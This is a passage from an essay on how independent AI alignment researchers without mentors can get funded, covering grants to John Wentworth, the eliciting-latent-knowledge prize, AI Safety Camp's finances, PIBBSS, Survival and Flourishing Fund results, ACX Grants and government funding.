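By April 2021 the decision was easy. Four of the six managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score, and one did not score it. On the −5 to +5 scale that the fund later described, those scores would average at least 3.0 even if the lower score were −5, enough to clear the fund's highest published threshold.

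Wentworth wanted to test whether the concepts people use are such natural features of the world that almost any trained AI model would learn similar ones. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the application for the Long-Term Future Fund, found this very exciting, but would have supported Wentworth anyway because of his earlier work. Hubinger also cited the enthusiasm of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. All three were at MIRI, so their opinions were not very independent. But Wentworth's posts were public, so a fund manager who distrusted all three could read them.

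The $50,000 grant later that year left Wentworth free to choose what to work on. Bergal and colleagues explain that the fund recommended the grant to a private donor because general research might include work that a charity could not pay for. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for Wentworth and $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell. Wentworth had already received $200,000 of his amount as an early speculation grant.

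### What public work costs

Wentworth thought that someone who knew what he did in 2018 and already wanted to do this research would need only a few months to prepare. Those months would still be unpaid. He never went to graduate school, but his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme. Someone with less mathematics would need longer.

Most of the preparation is writing. Wentworth told applicants to start with two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of people who could answer clearly got funded. His guess was plausible in the second half of 2021, because the fund approved 54% of the applications it fully evaluated and complained of having too few good projects. By 2023–24 the approval rate had fallen to 23.7%, and an equally clear answer would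 have been less likely to get funding.

He advised originators to use knowledge that other alignment researchers lack. He drew on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. He also repeated a warning from Adam Shimi that people who try to do something new usually pick the most obvious direction, which everyone else has already tried. A grantmaker could roughly test an unfamiliar proposal by asking what the applicant knows that others would have needed to find the idea first.

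Publishing suits some researchers much better than others. A slow writer may need weeks for a post that takes someone else a day, and some mathematics is hard to explain to readers from another tradition. Experienced researchers also ignore most posts that don't look promising, although Wentworth found they were much more likely to respond when asked directly. A researcher whose idea looks unpromising at first may therefore have to message many of them directly.

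### Prizes

Contest judges can focus on an answer to a set problem and worry less about who wrote it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, invited proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 proposals earned honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000.

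The contest paid decently for a good idea but was a poor way to make a living. The average prize, excluding honourable mentions, was about $7,800, which would last about seven weeks at the rate the Long-Term Future Fund paid Tamsin Leake ($30,000 for six months). Most entrants earned nothing. Averaged over all the proposals, the contest paid about $1,400 each, or around $17 an hour if a typical proposal took two full weeks.

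In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund spent $72,000 on a research and networking retreat for the prize winners. A winner who knew nobody in the field could meet several people there who might write them a reference. The retreat doesn't show how many winners went on to full-time research, and some of them may have been in the field already.

Contests help people without a sponsor more than they help people who come up with new problems. The organiser chooses the problem, so even a brilliant answer to a different one is ineligible. A prize for the best new problem would avoid this, but the judges would again have to assess unfamiliar proposals.

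### Leading a project at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which people lead small teams on projects they proposed. Its organisers look for researchers who might become well known later, and describe this as a way to avoid competing with other programmes for scarce mentors.

A project plan and some experience replace the endorsement. According to AI Safety Camp, a research lead qualifies after a year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organisation, or a programme such as MATS or an earlier camp, and other research experience can count too. People with less experience can join somebody else's team. AI Safety Camp reported that, for one edition, the organiser responsible for research projects gave feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19. MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of applicants in summer 2026, though the two applicant pools are very different.

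One organiser mainly checked whether the project lead had thought about AI risk and could explain how the project might reduce it. Someone leading a project they came up with can easily pass this test. Many projects that pass will still fail, and the organisers expect participants to judge for themselves whether a project is worth joining.

For its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp planned to pay stipends of $1,500 to each lead and $1,000 to each team member for about three months, but only if it raised $300,000. A lead therefore needs another income, but gets collaborators and perhaps some results to show a funder.

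The organisers count about $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp. Roughly 65% of it went to two projects, one on policy for high-risk AI and one arguing that advanced AI is inherently unsafe. Five projects on technical alignment received about $214,000, of which $125,000 was a single grant for research on modularity. The smallest grant, about $3,000, went to David Reber to demonstrate Michael Cohen's idea, so at least one of these grants depended on an established researcher.

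### Why the camp keeps running out of money

The Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp repeated grants, including $85,000 in 2021. Habryka heard broadly good things from participants but had low expectations of the research. He worried most that participants might get too little feedback from experienced people. Every team at one camp had produced something, such as a paper or a code repository, but he saw no comments from alignment researchers on any of it.

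Because the camp does not need mentors, it can take on more people without waiting for senior researchers to have time. But a team may then repeat old work without anyone senior noticing.

AI Safety Camp's finances later became precarious. The organisers had to freeze a year of salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator left. They ran the ninth edition, which opened applications for 29 projects, without funding. At one point the camp had €5,000 from one donor and offers totalling $7,000 from five others, which depended on it raising another $21,000.

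AI Safety Camp survived, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for it. Of that, $110,000 was a matching pledge, which the camp could collect only by finding other donors. Remmelt Ellen then asked for between $20,000 and $90,000 on Manifund, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. In late January 2026, with 41 days left, the appeal had raised nothing.

Defenders of the camp mostly point to its low cost. The organisers said they could run 25 projects if they raised $40,000 on top of a small surplus. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $40,000. Zvi Mowshowitz put the camp at the top of his recommendations for programmes that bring people into the field. One former participant guessed that it cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS. He had got more out of MATS and thought the camp's projects were lower in quality, but still thought the camp was clearly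 worth running.

Its list of successful alumni includes two founders of Apollo Research. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, credits MATS with Apollo's existence, so a donor comparing the two programmes risks counting Apollo twice.

The camp also hosts projects that aim to stop or slow AI development, and some donors would fund technical research but not those projects. When one person suggested letting donors choose, the organisers replied that they spent most of their time on logistics for everyone, and that separate fundraising could cause conflict among them. They later let donors who gave at least $5,000 choose a direction. The camp's openness to unusual projects seems to have made it harder to fund, because almost every donor can find something in it to dislike.

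### PIBBSS and the pull of the mainstream

PIBBSS, the interdisciplinary fellowship whose mentors persuaded Hubinger in 2021, is now called Principles of Intelligence. It judges candidates mostly on research ability shown in another field. Candidates send a CV and a letter, do a work trial that includes a research proposal, and then interview. PIBBSS matches them with mentors during this process, so they don't need a sponsor when they apply, but a mentor has to want to work with them before they can start.

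Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund and explained the decision in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). Kidd wrote that MATS selects people to fit established mentors' preferences rather than for their original ideas. He also thought people starting new research directions need about 12 to 24 months of support, much longer than MATS offered at the time. His examples of what PIBBSS could produce included Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics to study AI models and Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI companies liable for harm under tort law.

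Kidd worried that PIBBSS was moving from this sort of work towards mainstream interpretability. That might attract more funding, but he thought it would be a mistake, because the field needed a place for "weird ideas".

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had recently stepped down as its leader, replied that she was not entirely satisfied with its first two years of research. She had seen interesting theories go nowhere because nothing forced them to make testable predictions. She wanted 10% to 15% of the fellows to do experimental machine learning, and would start to worry if the share passed 20%. A PIBBSS mentor who works on interpretability suggested 10% to 20%, about half of it in interpretability.

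Who selects fellows may matter more than these percentages. PIBBSS also supports researchers for longer as affiliates, and its research director, Lucas Teixeira, acknowledged that the affiliate programme took fewer risks and followed his team's research tastes more closely. When asked whether it would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, whose work did not depend much on quick experiments, Teixeira thought it would. A researcher with a new idea might be less sure, since even a programme for unusual ideas has to decide which ones are promising.

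Kidd was in a similar position as a donor. He didn't know how to evaluate speculative research and relied on PIBBSS to do it. He knew and respected its operations director and had admired Ammann's plans for it, so he still made the grant based on personal trust, but in people at PIBBSS rather than in the researchers.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results show how much an unusual programme can depend on a few admirers. This table gives the amounts that each group of evaluators recommended, and the amounts from a simulated evaluator that averaged all their preferences. Evaluators in a third track recommended nothing for any of the four.

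| | Main track (six people) | Freedom track (three people) | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 |
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Live Theory | $69,000 | $59,000 | $0 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |

The simulated evaluator directed only about a tenth of the money, so the zeros don't mean the average evaluator thought these projects were worthless. But it allocated $676,000 to FAR.AI, a much more established organisation. If the averaged preferences had determined all the funding, PIBBSS and the camp would probably have received far less.

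All but $20,000 of PIBBSS's million dollars was a matching pledge, so PIBBSS had to raise money elsewhere to collect it. If the fund matched outside donations one for one, PIBBSS had to raise $994,000 to collect the full amount. If the fund gave three dollars for every dollar donated, PIBBSS had to raise about $331,000. Applicants who chose matching got a boost in the evaluation, but this option suits an organisation that already has donors, not an originator who knows none.

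### Patrons and popular votes

In *Alignment Fellowship*, a donor asked for advice on an idea to give about three people two years of money each to work on whatever they liked. The donor was looking for people keen to reduce existential risk who had to spend much of their time earning a living. Anyone could nominate anyone, and each member of the Alignment Forum would have one vote, which they could pass to somebody else. The top three would win. The post did not call for applications, and there is no public sign that anyone received the money.

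Most of the advice was to drop the vote. Commenters expected it to become a popularity contest in which candidates campaigned instead of doing research. An unfamiliar idea would also do badly, because most voters would not have read about it.

The donor preferred a proposal called Eigentrust, in which people rate each other and a rating counts for more if it comes from someone whom others rate highly. If 300 people took part with equal votes, each would have about 0.33% of the total. Under Eigentrust, a respected researcher might hold 5% and pass a fifth of it to an unknown newcomer, who would then have 1%, or about three times an equal share. This would help only newcomers whom a respected person has noticed, so it amounts to a sponsor's endorsement expressed as a number.

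Another suggestion was to give smaller grants to more people. One commenter thought that even $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years would relieve many people of a lot of worry. The donor had mentioned the Thiel Fellowship's $200,000 as a possible amount. Three awards of that size would cost $600,000, which could instead support eight to ten people at the lower rate, though probably not anyone who has children or lives in an expensive city.

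That commenter had already been a patron on a small scale. They had sought out a mathematics PhD and given them about $12,000, and this person went on to find "glitch tokens", pieces of text that make language models behave strangely. A patron like this doesn't require a reference or track record but does have to notice the researcher, so it helps researchers to spend time where patrons do.

### General grants

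ACX Grants, run by the writer Scott Alexander, takes proposals on almost any topic. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander announced 42 grants from 654 applications, an acceptance rate of 6.4%. Most of the grants were unrelated to AI, including projects on corn, screwworms and kidney donation.

Adam Morris received $15,000 to train language models to report accurately on how they make decisions. Morris and his collaborators had some early evidence that training improves this ability, and planned to build a benchmark for it. He was looking for collaborators with experience in technical AI safety, which suggests he was not relying on a mentor from the field.

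Aaron Silverbook's project is a better example of an idea a conventional funder might have laughed at. AI models learn from text, so some people worry that stories about dangerous AI will teach models to be dangerous. Alexander had joked that, if this were true, one could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about AI behaving well. Silverbook offered to generate the books, and Alexander gave him $5,000 for computing. Alexander presented it as a long shot, but at that price it didn't need to be very likely to work. He already knew of Silverbook, though, and had written about one of his earlier projects.

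These grants are open to people with no connection to alignment, but applicants compete with proposals on every other subject, and Alexander turned down some proposals because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth. Experts read only the shortlist. The AI experts included Habryka, and the outside consultants included Neel Nanda and Alexander Turner, so an applicant trying to avoid the usual judges could easily be assessed by them anyway. Alexander expected to open the next round in late 2026 or early 2027.

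Researchers without a sponsor can also seek government money. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose 60 alignment projects to fund, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. This could help a researcher who has a good idea but has never written a grant application. But not all the winners were outsiders, since they included LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI.

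Independent researchers can also apply to academic funding agencies through virtual institutes, such as the Ronin Institute in the United States, which administer the grant and usually charge less than a university. A board member of one such institute described this option during the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session, but warned that it could still be difficult without a PhD or publications.

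### The founders who had no mentors

Linda Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp, objected in the same session that the field's first founders had managed without safety mentors. She called their example a "proof of concept" and added that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. In her view, an organisation is just what a collaboration between independent researchers turns into.

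The founders may still have learned to do research from people in other fields, as Shimi did in distributed computing. We can therefore infer little from their example about someone who has never had any research supervisor.

A funder's cost per founder also depends heavily on how many people tried and failed, which is unknown. Suppose there were ten founders, and a funder had paid everyone who tried a one-year stipend of $60,000. That would have cost $600,000 per founder if 100 people had tried, and $6 million if 1,000 had. A funder might be happy to pay either amount for a good new organisation, but it can't tell which amount to expect by looking only at the ten founders.

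The field has also changed since then. When there were no safety mentors, not having one was no evidence about a person's ability. Suppose that 1,000 people now want to do alignment research and 100 of them would be excellent. Mentors take on 100 people, of whom 50 are excellent. Of the other 900, only 50, or about 5.6%, are excellent, compared with 10% before the mentors chose. A grantmaker would be right to think a little less of someone without a mentor. But a funder who considers only people with mentors will miss half of the 100 excellent people.

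Linsefors's second claim, about support, is harder to dispute. The founders had no Alignment Forum where they could get comments, and no camp to find them a team. Adam Gleave, whom she was answering, agreed that online forums helped, and said flourishing communities of independent researchers would make long-term independent work more attractive to him. But he thought independent work in 2020 was still much worse than working for an organisation.

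A funder could find out more by supporting a group of people without mentors and following all of them, including those who give up. Twenty stipends of $25,000 would cost $500,000. The chance of at least one success among the twenty would be 88% if one in ten such people does something outstanding, and 18% if one in a hundred does. The funder would have to decide in advance what counts as a success and wait several years before checking the results.
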